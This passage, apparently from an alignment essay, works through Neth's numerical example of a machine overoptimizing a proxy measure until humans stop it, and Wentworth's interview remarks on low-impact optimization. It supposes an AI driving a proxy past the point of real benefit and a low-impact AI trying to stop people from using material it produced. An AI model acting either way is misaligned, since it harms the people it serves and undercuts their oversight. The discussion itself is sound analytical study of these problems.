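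Neth considers a version of this reply in which people let the machine optimize an imperfect measure and stop it when things start to get worse, rather than fixing the amount of searching in advance. In his example, two things have value, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. The true value of a situation is x + y, but the machine measures and maximizes only x.

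If the optimizer starts with x and y both at 3, the true value is 6. If it uses the spare resources first, it can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, which brings the true value to 6.58, close to the best possible total of 6.64. Raising x further requires taking resources from y, and if nobody intervenes, the optimizer ends with x at about 4.25, y at 0 and a true value of 4.25. Stopping it when x reached about 3.58 would have kept the gain of about 0.58 over the starting value.

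To stop the machine at the right moment, people have to notice that things are getting worse, even though they cannot measure everything they care about. Neth points out that the harm may be delayed or have another cause, and that the machine has to let people switch it off. Delay is a particular problem for bodily boundaries. If a machine exposes a town to a chemical that causes illness ten years later, stopping it when the first patients fall ill is too late for everyone who has already breathed in the chemical.

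A machine could instead optimize for having little effect on the world. In AXRP's interview, Wentworth says that limiting impact is closely related to natural abstractions, because most goals concern distant things and therefore depend on the information that travels far. He expects people could specify low impact fairly well, but thinks the resulting machine could do little of interest. If people asked it for a material that took enormous energy to produce, it would make as little as possible. The interviewer suggests raising the permitted impact step by step until people have enough of the material. Wentworth replies that people presumably want the material to change the world with it, so a machine optimizing for low impact would also try to stop them from using it.
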